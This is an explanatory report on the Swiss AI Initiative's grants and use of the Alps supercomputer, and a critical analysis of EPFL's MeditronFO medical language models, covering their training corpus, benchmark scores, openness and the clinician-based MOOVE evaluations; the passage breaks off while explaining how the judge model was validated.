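# Swiss AI Initiative research beyond Apertus: Meditron and other projects on the Alps supercomputer

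## What the Swiss AI Initiative funds and on what terms

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme that gives scientists computing time on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, and expects open models, data and software in return. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, started it in December 2023 and lead it jointly. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which belongs to ETH Zurich, runs Alps. The funded projects cover language models, medicine, weather and climate, chemistry, physics, robotics and education. The initiative measures its support mainly in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

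The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a general-purpose language model released in September 2025 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5, which also handles images and audio, followed in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

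### Models, benchmarks and openness

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine each prediction, and training adjusts them using a very large body of text. Few research groups can afford to train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing general model, called the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical guidelines and worked cases. Many of the initiative's project titles contain the term "foundation model", which means a large model that others can adapt in this way. Foundation models can also work with data other than text, such as satellite images or molecules.

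Researchers compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but someone has to read free-text answers. Because expert readers are slow and expensive, many groups have a second language model grade each answer against written criteria or pick the better of two. This makes thousands of comparisons affordable, but it also introduces the second model's biases, such as a preference for long answers, so its scores are weaker evidence than a specialist's verdict.

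Two meanings of "open" matter for the initiative's releases. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its developer has not fully published the training data or methods. A fully open model's parameters, training data and training code are all public. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between Apertus and some companies' "open weights" releases. An outsider can search a fully open model's training data for leaked benchmark questions, but has to rely on the developer's word about an open-weight model's data. Apertus 1.5 also carries the Apache 2.0 licence (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*), so companies as well as researchers may adapt it.

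### Who runs the initiative and who pays

The Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between the AI centres of ETH Zurich and EPFL, runs the initiative. Both schools staff its boards equally. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* names Alexander Ilic of ETH Zurich and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche of EPFL as executive co-directors.

A steering committee makes the scientific decisions, including appointing research area leads, allocating resources and setting strategy. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power. The Swiss AI Initiative lists Andreas Krause and Ana Klimovic as members from ETH Zurich and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut from EPFL, with an observer from CSCS. Krause, Jaggi and Bosselut also lead projects that the initiative funds. This overlap is probably hard to avoid in a country of Switzerland's size, but it makes the external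 review of large proposals important.

The programme's cash funding is modest. The ETH Board, which oversees the two schools and their sister research institutes (the ETH Domain), allocated CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, or about 5 million a year. The schools and outside funders add to this. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions CHF 20 million twice in one paragraph, which reads like two separate sums, but the Swiss AI Initiative itself counts only one. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner of the institute, and the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI* lists Google, the watchmaker Audemars Piguet and the private bank Julius Baer as industry members.

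The bigger contribution is access to Alps. The part of Alps that matters for AI has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, in groups of four. CSCS uses software to divide Alps into separate platforms, some of them for conventional simulation or weather prediction. Coles and colleagues describe one, called Clariden, as the initiative's main platform. CSCS can move chips between platforms, and did so to speed up the training of Apertus.

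### The first phase

The Swiss AI Initiative began without open calls. It set up research areas, appointed professors to lead them, and committed more than 10 million GPU hours to a first phase that ran until September 2024. It described the plan as five areas of application and five of basic research, but listed six areas of basic research.

| Area | Scientific leads |
|---|---|
| **Application** | |
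| Sciences | Brbic, Schwaller, Marinkovic |
| Health | Rätsch, Salathé, Fellay |
| Education | Käser, Sachan |
| Sustainability and climate | Mishra, Schemm, Hoefler, Salzmann |
| Robotics and ego-centric vision (video from the wearer's own viewpoint) | Alahi, Pollefeys, Katzschmann |
| **Basic research** | |
| Fundamentals of foundation models | Yang, He, Zdeborova, Flammarion |
| Human-AI alignment (making models act as people intend) | Ash, Gulcehre |
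| Security, privacy and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) | Troncoso, Tramèr |
| Multimodal models (text together with images or sound) | Cotterell, Zamir |
| Tools and infrastructure for scaling | Klimovic, Falsafi |
| Advanced language models | Bosselut, Jaggi, Schlag |

The last row became Apertus: Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, name the same three people as its leads.

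### The open calls

Since 2025 research groups have competed for time on Alps. The Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours that year and the same amount in 2026. Its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* describes two kinds of grant. Large grants last one year and target projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours, with two calls a year. Small grants last six months and provide up to 32,000 GPU hours. They require a two-page proposal, and reviewers consider new applications every month. According to *Swiss AI Members*, the initiative asks everyone who leads a funded project to review up to one small-grant proposal a month, and warns that repeated refusals may count against later applications. Projects that need between 32,000 and 500,000 hours don't fit neatly into either category, though the 2025 guidelines for large grants did allow smaller requests.

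EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* sets out who could apply in the fourth large call, which closed on 14 September 2026. The main applicant had to work at a Swiss public university or research institution, as a professor or as a senior researcher with a doctorate and at least two years of research experience. Co-applicants could come from public institutions abroad. Companies, charities and public administrations could join as partners but could not request or use computing time.

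In early 2025, the rules still required at least one lead to hold a permanent or tenure-track post in the ETH Domain, and they allowed companies to be applicants. Now a professor at a cantonal university can lead a large project, while companies have a more limited role. Companies can still get time on Alps in some form. In May 2026, GGBA, the agency that promotes western Switzerland to foreign investors, reported that the start-up Neurosoft Bioelectronics had won a computing grant from the initiative.

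The fourth call invited proposals on language models, multimodal models, AI safety, education, science, health, climate and weather, robotics, and the use of AI in democratic processes, including the media, the courts and public administration. The spring 2025 call had the same nine topics, and the initiative was willing to consider others in both years. External reviewers judge the science, the team, the expected impact and whether the work can succeed within a year. Two reviewers from CSCS then check whether the software is ready and uses the chips efficiently, and whether the budget and timeline are realistic.

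The Swiss AI Initiative now offers less money for staff. For 2025 it set aside about CHF 2 million, capped at 1 million per project, and required applicants to add 50% in matching funds. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* gives the same total and cap for the second call. The 2026 call offered up to CHF 200,000 for staff and research costs, but only in exceptional cases. The initiative still lent projects its own engineers, for a total of 48 person-months, and EPFL offers postdoctoral fellowships jointly with it. Large grants now mostly provide computing time, so teams generally have to find staff elsewhere.

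The Swiss AI Initiative's promise of openness is less binding than its slogans suggest. The grants are meant to produce "open science artifacts", and applicants must explain how they intend to distribute and license their results. But open science is one item on a list of criteria, of which a proposal should match several. After accepting a project, the initiative may ask it to clarify "how or if results will be open sourced". When the institute began, the ETH Board likewise said that researchers would open-source their models "whenever possible". There are good reasons for this leeway, since a hospital cannot simply publish its patients' scans. But a grant does not prove that a project has released anything, and each project's models, data and code need checking separately. The 2025 guidelines do require a final report and an acknowledgement of both CSCS and the initiative.

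### How much computing this is

If Alps is rounded down to 10,000 chips, a grant of 500,000 GPU hours equals 50 hours on the whole supercomputer. The first commitment of 10 million GPU hours equals 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. A single chip would need more than 1,100 years to provide that much computing, a comparison the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024) made at the launch.

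Spread over a year, half a million GPU hours keep about 57 chips running continuously. The largest small grant keeps about seven running for six months. The yearly budget of 10 to 20 million GPU hours is between 11 and 23 percent of what 10,000 chips could deliver running continuously for a year.

Training the larger version of Apertus took over 6 million GPU hours across roughly three months, Coles and colleagues report. That is equivalent to 25 days of the whole machine, or a dozen grants of 500,000 GPU hours. By comparison, the initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours to all the winning projects in its third large call. A team with an ordinary large grant can fine-tune a big model or train a smaller, specialised one, but it doesn't have enough computing time to build another Apertus.

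### The projects on the list

The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* list had 17 entries in June 2026, including Apertus under its working title, "Swiss LLM". The grouping by field below is this report's, not the initiative's, and some projects would fit in two fields. Most projects have several academic leads, but the table gives only the first.

| Field | Project | First-named lead |
|---|---|---|
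| Language models and methods | Swiss LLM (Apertus) | Imanol Schlag, ETH AI Center |
| | Democratizing LLMs for Global Languages | Antoine Bosselut, EPFL |
| | FlexLM (compressing language models) | Torsten Hoefler, ETH Zurich |
| | Learning To Scale Next-Level Generative Models | Volkan Cevher, EPFL |
| | Foundations of Multimodal Learning | Amir Zamir, EPFL |
| Health | Clintextualization | Mary-Anne Hartley, EPFL |
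| | 3D Vision Language Model For Radiology | Michael Krauthammer, University of Zurich |
| | Virtual Patient Platform (cancer care) | Charlotte Bunne, EPFL |
| Science and climate | Multimodal Multitask LLMs for Chemistry and Catalysis | Philippe Schwaller, EPFL |
| | Foundation models for life and molecules | Philippe Schwaller, EPFL |
| | Foundation Models for Many-Body Quantum Physics | Giuseppe Carleo, EPFL |
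| | Large Foundation Models for Climate and Weather | Sebastian Schemm, University of Cambridge |
| Robotics | Multimodal World Foundation Models for Physical AI | Alexandre Alahi, EPFL |
| | 4D capture and dexterous manipulation (surgery) | Robert Katzschmann, ETH Zurich |
| Safety | COMPL-AI++ (testing safety and legal compliance) | Martin Vechev, ETH Zurich |
| | From Training a Model to Raising a Model | Robert West, EPFL |
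| Education | Integrating Pedagogy into Large Language Models | Mrinmaya Sachan, ETH Zurich |

Much of this continues the first phase. The climate project has all four original climate leads plus one more, and the physical AI, education and language-model projects also include people from the matching first-phase areas. The exception is health, where none of the three first-phase leads is on the three current projects. Hartley, who leads one of the health projects, heads the EPFL group behind the Meditron medical models.

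The list gives titles and names but no GPU hours, dates or results, so an entry shows only that a project received computing time. It also leaves out many small grants. The initiative's separate member list, which covers holders of both kinds of grant, has more than 110 names. They include Oliver Fuhrer of the national weather service MeteoSwiss and Petar Tsankov of the company LatticeFlow AI, neither of whom leads any of the 17 listed projects.

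The list also predates the latest awards. Projects from the third large call were due to start in July 2026, and the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* gives their combined 8.5 million GPU hours but does not name them. Their planned start was about three months after the deadline for proposals. At that pace, projects from the fourth call would begin around the turn of the year.

### Which papers count as the initiative's work

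Because the list is so incomplete, a paper counts here as the initiative's work if its acknowledgements credit the initiative or if the initiative itself claims the work. Use of Alps alone is not enough, because CSCS serves many other scientists on the same machine. A weather model that ran on Alps, for example, may have come through the platform for weather prediction without the initiative's support. A professor's name on the list is not enough either, since most of these groups have other grants and publish much unrelated work.

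The rule relies on the duty to acknowledge support, so it will miss papers that omit the acknowledgement. That seems better than the opposite error, which would credit the initiative with a large part of Swiss AI research.

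## How the Meditron medical models are built

Meditron is a series of medical language models from EPFL. Its newest generation, MeditronFO (for "Fully Open"), counts as the initiative's work because *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) credits project 27 of the Swiss AI Initiative and computing time on Alps. The first Meditron came out shortly before the initiative began, and EPFL trained it on a different machine.

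### From a single model to a method

Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (*MEDITRON-70B*, 2023) built their model from Llama 2, Meta's general model with open weights. They continued its original training on 48.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from medical research papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines, plus 1% general text to limit forgetting. They used 128 Nvidia A100 chips in EPFL's own cluster. At the speed they report, one pass through the training text would take about 13 days, or some 41,000 GPU hours.

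The group published the model's parameters and code, but only some of the guidelines. It had collected 46,469 from 16 sources, and eight of those sources allowed redistribution, which left 35,733 to release. A later addition from the research database PubMed brought the public set to about 37,000, according to *Clinical Guidelines*. Meta did not disclose Llama 2's training data. Hernández Cano and colleagues advised against using Meditron in medical applications without further work and testing, including randomised trials.

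The next generation, Meditron-3, included a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. OpenMeditron's *Llama-3.1 Meditron-3[70B]* lists only the types of training data, such as guidelines, journal articles and synthetic diagnostic conversations. Users must share their contact details before downloading the parameters. Meta's licence applies, and the developers restrict the model to research.

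MeditronFO, a method for turning any open base model into a medical one, followed in a preprint in May 2026. Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) reported its launch that June. EPFL's LiGHT laboratory developed the method and shares its work on the Hugging Face website as EPFLiGHT. There, EPFLiGHT's *MeditronFO* offers six finished models and the training corpus.

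In Netzwoche's *Wie die EPFL offene KI-Modelle für die Medizin entwickelt* (2026), Mary-Anne Hartley, who heads the laboratory, gave a practical reason for the change. New open models appear almost every week, so a medical version of any one of them may be out of date by the time it is ready. Some users also must run a model locally on modest hardware, while others need a particular language or licence. Hartley compared Meditron to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced. For her, the method, the clinical values and the physicians' involvement make a new model a Meditron, even if every parameter is different.

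### Building the corpus

The method starts with eight public sets of medical questions and answers. MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, supplies 84% of the examples. The others cover US licensing exams (MedQA), research abstracts (PubMedQA), Spanish residency exams, African medicine (two versions of AfriMed-QA) and health questions from the public. The team used only the training portions and converted them into conversations with step-by-step reasoning.

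A language model then labelled each conversation by specialty, severity, type of patient and setting. The labels showed that the public sets contain too little on poorly equipped clinics, children, older people and open-ended diagnosis. The team decided to fill these gaps with synthetic examples.

Four physicians first reviewed the prompts for generating the question-and-answer pairs, along with three sample pairs per prompt template. At their request, the team told the generating model to keep treatments that are still standard in poorer countries, and to state where a patient lives and how the illness develops. Questions could contain misleading details, but answers had to stick to the evidence. The physicians also had the team exclude weak sources and phrasing that was too specific to the United States.

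GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then wrote the new examples. For exam-style questions, it received five existing questions and an instruction to write a new one. For guideline questions, it received one complete guideline and an instruction to write ten multiple-choice cases based strictly on that text. For clinical cases, it received five cases from MOOVE, EPFL's platform for evaluating medical models, and an instruction to write a sixth.

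| Part of the corpus | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 216,719 | 43.9 |
| Synthetic exam questions | 214,654 | 70.4 |
| Questions from guidelines | 145,681 | 12.5 |
| Synthetic clinical cases | 24,465 | 23 |
| **Total** | **601,519** | **150** |

Synthetic examples make up about 64% of the corpus and 71% of its tokens. To reduce errors, the team had GPT-OSS-120B attempt each question with a known answer up to eight times, stopping when its response matched that answer. This check is meaningful for public exam questions, but GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the answer key for the synthetic ones, so a match there shows only that its answers are consistent. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so they could not be checked this way.

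Two of the headline figures for the corpus are misleading. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say that emergency care rose from 15.0% to 38.7% in the corpus, and life-threatening cases from 8.6% to 31.8%, but their detailed analysis gives those numbers only for the clinical cases modelled on MOOVE, which are 4% of the examples. In the much larger set of synthetic exam questions, life-threatening cases rose from 2.2% to 16.3%. Adult patients also rose from 35.8% to 84.6% of that set, so the questions probably did little to improve coverage of children and older people.

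The other figure, 46,469 guidelines, is the size of the 2023 collection. According to the appendix, the 145,681 questions came from only 16,300 guidelines, or about nine questions per guideline. Part of the difference may come from WikiDoc, a crowdsourced site in the 2023 collection that the physicians wanted to exclude.

Finally, the team removed training examples that overlapped with test questions. A program flagged every example that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test question, then compared the two texts more closely and deleted near matches. This method catches copies and light rewording, but not questions that test the same facts in new words. The list of tests checked also omits HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and the MOOVE cases that the team used for evaluation.

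### Fine-tuning

The team fine-tuned six base models on the corpus. Apertus (in two sizes), the European EuroLLM (in two sizes) and OLMo-2-32B are fully open. Google's Gemma-3-27B is only open-weight, but it is useful for comparison because Google has adapted it into its own medical model, MedGemma-27B.

All six runs used sequences of 4,096 tokens and AdamW, a standard optimiser. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, rose briefly at the start and then declined.

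| Base model | GH200 chips | Sequences per step | Peak learning rate | Time | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 32 | 128 | 0.00001 | 6 h 39 min | 213 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 32 | 256 | 0.000005 | 5 h 34 min | 178 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 32 | 256 | 0.000001 | 5 h 2 min | 161 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 32 | 256 | 0.00001 | 3 h 45 min | 120 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 16 | 128 | 0.00001 | 43 min | 11 |
| Apertus-8B | 16 | 128 | 0.00002 | 2 h 30 min | 40 |

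The total of 723 GPU hours is about 2% of the largest of the initiative's small grants. It excludes synthetic data generation, evaluation and experimental runs, which may have used far more GPU time. Still, it supports Hartley's case for a reusable method, because once the corpus exists, a group with a few dozen chips can adapt a new base model in a working day.

### Results on medical benchmarks

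Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on HealthBench. Three of the multiple-choice sets come from the same collections as the training questions. The fourth, MedXpertQA, contains expert-level questions from a collection outside the training corpus. For HealthBench, the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3-235B scored the answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Each cell in the table gives the percentage score before and after fine-tuning.

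| Base model | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedXpertQA | HealthBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 52.43 → 56.32 | 60.64 → 68.58 | 66.80 → 75.20 | 12.33 → 16.90 | 43.72 → 51.86 | 47.18 → 53.77 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 59.10 → 57.83 | 66.22 → 69.44 | 72.00 → 76.60 | 13.02 → 17.96 | 31.03 → 44.00 | 48.27 → 53.17 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 54.94 → 54.79 | 66.61 → 63.16 | 73.60 → 78.00 | 14.61 → 14.61 | 43.72 → 46.22 | 50.70 → 51.36 |
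| Apertus-8B | 45.80 → 48.74 | 51.14 → 58.44 | 37.60 → 75.60 | 11.71 → 13.67 | 31.61 → 45.38 | 35.57 → 48.37 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 37.84 → 46.98 | 48.55 → 49.73 | 40.00 → 67.40 | 10.33 → 11.63 | 23.00 → 37.53 | 31.94 → 42.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62.75 → 63.71 | 76.20 → 77.61 | 74.60 → 75.80 | 16.69 → 18.00 | 57.49 → 58.02 | 57.55 → 58.63 |

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report an average of 51.52 for OLMo-2-32B before fine-tuning, but the model's five scores average 48.27. Fine-tuning therefore raised the average by 4.9 points rather than the published 1.65.

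Apertus-70B has the best result among the fully open models. Its average score rose by 6.59 points, with gains of 3.89, 7.94, 8.40, 4.57 and 8.14 points on the five tests, so no single test accounts for most of the rise.

Apertus-8B appears to have gained much more, 12.8 points, but PubMedQA alone accounts for 7.6 of them. The base model scored 37.6% on that test, close to what guessing among its three possible answers would give. An apparently later model card, EPFLiGHT's *Apertus 8B MeditronFO* on the hosting service FriendliAI, lists the base model at 74.3%. The difference most likely comes from the test procedure, because the base model is supposed to be the same. On that card, fine-tuning lowers the PubMedQA score by 2.9 points, and the average gain shrinks to 5.9 points. The larger model's gain changes less, and EPFLiGHT's *Apertus 70B MeditronFO* card on the same service lists it as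 6.2 points. Both cards also describe a revised corpus of 533,888 examples and a different HealthBench grader, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Every model's average score rose, but two of the gains were small. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues treat gains above 2.5 points as clearly significant, and EuroLLM-22B (0.66) and Gemma (1.08) gained less. Some scores on individual benchmarks fell. EuroLLM-22B lost 3.45 points on MedQA and a fraction of a point on MedMCQA, and it did not improve on MedXpertQA. OLMo lost 1.27 points on MedMCQA.

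MedGemma-27B still has the highest average, 60.67, almost seven points above the best fully open model. It scores 86.10% on MedQA, compared with 77.61% for the MeditronFO version of Gemma. These results don't fit well with the claim in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), from EPFL's LiGHT Lab, that the new models beat leading partially open systems. The claim is based on open-ended answers. On HealthBench, the MeditronFO version of Gemma, which isn't fully open, scores 58.02 and MedGemma scores 55.92. But unmodified Gemma already scores 57.49, so three quarters of that lead existed before EPFL's training began.

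MeditronFO does worse than its predecessor, the Llama 3.1 version of Meditron, on medical exam questions but better in conversation. Apertus-70B-MeditronFO scores 68.58% on MedQA, compared with 84.6% for the Llama version. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, it scores 40.14%, compared with 13.05% for the Llama version. A smaller Qwen model graded the HealthBench Hard comparison, so its scores are lower than those in the table.

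### Which parts of the corpus matter

The team retrained Apertus-70B several times, leaving out one part of the corpus each time, to find out what each part contributes. The last column below shows the share of Auto-MOOVE comparisons each model won against unmodified Apertus-70B, with ties counting as half a win. In Auto-MOOVE, a language model picks the better of two answers.

| Training corpus | Medical average | HealthBench | Auto-MOOVE wins |
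|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.77 | 51.86 | 79.6 |
| Without public questions | 49.74 | 40.22 | 73.4 |
| Without synthetic exam questions | 52.69 | 51.95 | 78.7 |
| Without guideline questions | 54.34 | 52.22 | 78.7 |
| Without synthetic clinical cases | 53.69 | 51.39 | 75.5 |

The public questions matter most. Without them, the HealthBench score drops below the base model's 43.72, even though most of them are exam questions and HealthBench consists of conversations. The synthetic clinical cases have a noticeable effect on Auto-MOOVE for their small share of the corpus, but they also resemble its prompts most closely. The guideline questions, which feature prominently in EPFL's publicity, don't measurably improve the medical scores. Differences of half a point may well be due to chance, since the team reports only one run per variant, all with the same random seed.

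The choice of teacher model, which writes the answers, has a much larger effect. When the team replaced GPT-OSS-120B with the smaller Qwen3-30B, the average on the four multiple-choice tests rose from 54.25 to 56.22. But HealthBench Hard fell from 40.14 to 14.40, and Auto-MOOVE wins dropped to 41.7%, meaning the judge preferred the unmodified base model. So the improvement in open-ended answers depends heavily on imitating GPT-OSS-120B.

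### The cost to general ability

Fine-tuning on a narrow field can damage a model's other skills. The team checked for this with MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and IFEval (following explicit instructions, such as those on format and length). Apertus-70B's average fell from 54.10 to 40.74, and its IFEval score from 64.70 to 41.04. In the main text, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call the drops mild, which is hard to reconcile with a loss twice the size of the medical gain. Following instructions also matters in medicine, for instance when a doctor asks for a summary in a fixed format.

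The loss varies with the base model. OLMo improved slightly and EuroLLM-22B lost about one point, while the two small models lost four to six. Gemma lost 7.6 points, compared with 2.8 for Google's MedGemma. EPFL has improved since the Llama 3.1 version of Meditron, which lost 25 points.

Mixing general examples back into the training data is a common remedy for lost general ability. With an extra 10% from Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions and answers, Apertus-70B recovered to 61.92 on IFEval and 50.11 on the general average. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues write that this largely preserves the medical gains, and the multiple-choice average barely changed. But HealthBench Hard fell back to 32.58, close to the base model's 32.28, and Auto-MOOVE wins dropped from 79.6% to 57.7%. The team left the general examples out of its standard recipe and offers them as an option.

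### How open "fully open" is

EPFL announced MeditronFO as the world's first fully open medical language models. EPFL argues that hospitals and regulators need to examine what a medical model has learned. Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, the doctoral student who leads the project, compared this to the need to verify a clinician's training before trusting them.

The Meditron models based on Apertus, OLMo and EuroLLM are fully open by the usual definition, and the prompts used to generate the synthetic examples are also public. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues classify the Gemma version as only partially open because Google has not published Gemma's training data.

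"Fully open" accurately describes the Meditron team's own work, but the teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, is a weak point because OpenAI has not published its training data. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the corpus and, according to the later model cards, every answer in the revised corpus, including those to the public questions. An auditor can read each example but can't trace where its content came from or find out whether GPT-OSS-120B was trained on the test questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they suggest fully open teachers as future work.

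EPFL's description of the synthetic data as "clinician-reviewed" is also overstated. Physicians reviewed three sample pairs per prompt template, and only a handful of templates were used for 384,800 synthetic examples. That review can expose a badly designed prompt, but it gives almost no indication of how many individual answers are wrong. Because the corpus is published, other physicians can look for those errors.

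The models have a more permissive licence than the data used to train them. On Hugging Face, EPFLiGHT releases *Apertus 70B MeditronFO* and *Apertus 8B MeditronFO* under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Apertus. The page for the 70B model gives its intended use as "Research only" and warns that nobody has validated it for clinical deployment, but this is a safety warning, and the licence contains no such limit. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe the corpus's licence as research-use, and some of its sources have their own conditions. A company may therefore build a product on either model, but it would need to check the rights to the data before using the corpus to train its own model.

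## Clinical tests of Meditron and research on AI safety

EPFL tests whether doctors would find a model's advice useful or safe, which exam scores do not measure. It does this mainly with MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), an online platform where clinicians compare models' answers to medical cases.

### How MOOVE works

A clinician writes a case or a question. About 42% of the prompts describe a patient, while others ask about treatment, guidelines or the meaning of a test result. The median prompt has 46 words. Two models then answer, and the platform shows their answers in random order without naming the models. The clinician picks the better answer and scores each one on several criteria.

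*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from -2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to +2 (strong). The criteria vary somewhat between studies. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues use nine: harmlessness; fairness; understanding of the question; sound logic; completeness and relevance; awareness of context; communication; clarity; and agreement with guidelines.

By August 2026, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries had made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models.

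### The Lausanne hospital study

Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) used MOOVE to adapt a model to its clinicians' expectations. CHUV reports that 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases and contributed over 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used this feedback to train and test Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV, a 70-billion-parameter model from the generation before MeditronFO.

According to CHUV, the new version improved significantly on its base model in 11 respects, including safety, fairness and clarity, and performed comparably to leading proprietary systems. CHUV gives no scores and does not name those systems. It also does not say whether it kept the test cases separate from the training cases, or whether the clinicians who judged the result had also helped train the model. If they had, the gains partly show that the model learned their preferences.

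In *Keeping humans in the loop*, lead researcher Carra (2026) gives slightly smaller totals of 231 experts and 3,394 cases, and describes the study's paper as under review. Carra argues that a hospital needs its own model to protect patient data, adapt to local practice and avoid depending on one supplier. The study may well support this approach, but outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement until the scores are public.

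### Preferred answers and safe answers

Elhassan and colleagues, who work in the same EPFL laboratory as the Meditron team, examined whether the answers clinicians prefer are also safe. They ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which uses wins and losses to calculate a strength score for each model. A larger gap between two scores means the stronger model should win more often. They also counted harmlessness failures, which are ratings of -1 or -2 for harmlessness. The table shows seven of the models.

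| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | -0.25 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.53 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | -0.70 | 15.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher model that generated most of the MeditronFO corpus, was the most preferred model but also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Clinicians also preferred the Meditron version of Llama 3.3 to the original, even though it had more than twice the failure rate. The models did not all answer the same cases, so differences in case difficulty may explain part of these results. Still, the results are a good reason to test MeditronFO directly for harm.

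Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. One of their charts shows a correlation of -0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the 12 models in their main results table is about -0.06, or almost zero.

Their data on individual pairs of answers are more encouraging. In 5,162 comparisons, clinicians picked the answer they had scored as more harmless 54% of the time and the one they had scored as less harmless only 4% of the time. In the other 42%, the two answers had equal harmlessness scores. So when the scores differed, clinicians picked the safer answer about 93% of the time. They may have given higher scores to answers because they liked them, which would inflate this figure.

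A bigger problem is that preference is relative, so one answer wins even if both are dangerous. Failures were also concentrated in certain kinds of cases. When models had to interpret electrocardiograms, 89.9% of responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy. Harmlessness failures rose from 22.0% on shorter cases to 36.9% on longer ones, but models referred the longer cases to a human only slightly more often.

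Length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues describe the first three as surface features, but completeness also affects content, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign.

### Auto-MOOVE results

Auto-MOOVE replaces the clinicians with a language model, which compares two answers to a MOOVE prompt, picks the better one or declares a tie, and scores both from 1 to 5 on the nine criteria. The software randomly swaps the order of the answers because language models often favour whichever comes first.

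Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran 12,602 comparisons for each pair of models. With Qwen3-235B, their main judge, every MeditronFO model beat its base, with win rates from 67.2% for EuroLLM-22B to 92% for Apertus-8B. Ties count as half a win. The MeditronFO version of Gemma also beat Google's MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons. The appendix gives results from two other judges, and some of them differ considerably. A dash means the appendix gives no figure.

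| MeditronFO model and opponent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B against its base | 87.7 | 79.6 | 76.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B against its base | 84.8 | 83.7 | 67.5 |
| EuroLLM-22B against its base | 67.2 | 54.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B against MedGemma | 58.6 | 66.3 | – |

Five more judges from other model families and sizes also preferred the MeditronFO version of Apertus-70B, and its win rate across all eight judges ranged from 73.2% to 93.7%. GPT-OSS-120B gave it one of the lowest rates, although it had written the training answers and might have been expected to favour its own style. The result for EuroLLM-22B is much weaker, since one judge's ratings showed little difference and another judge preferred the base model.

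EPFL's training does not account for the whole lead over MedGemma, because even unmodified Gemma was preferred to MedGemma in 52.9% of cases with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues argue that HealthBench confirms the result "despite differing judges", but Qwen3-235B was the judge for both headline results. The appendix adds a second set of results for both tests, all judged by Qwen3-30B. Any bias that the Qwen models share could therefore affect both tests.

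The test prompts may not be entirely new to the MeditronFO models either. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say they drew the prompts from a separate part of MOOVE. But they also generated synthetic training cases from MOOVE examples, and their appendix lists 24,679 source cases for the synthetic data and 24,681 cases for Auto-MOOVE. The near-identical totals suggest that the two sets may overlap. Elhassan and colleagues later counted only 9,236 different prompts on the platform, so many of the 12,602 comparisons per pair probably reuse a prompt.

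### Checking the judge against 204 clinicians

To validate the judge, the team compared its choices with existing MOOVE ratings. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

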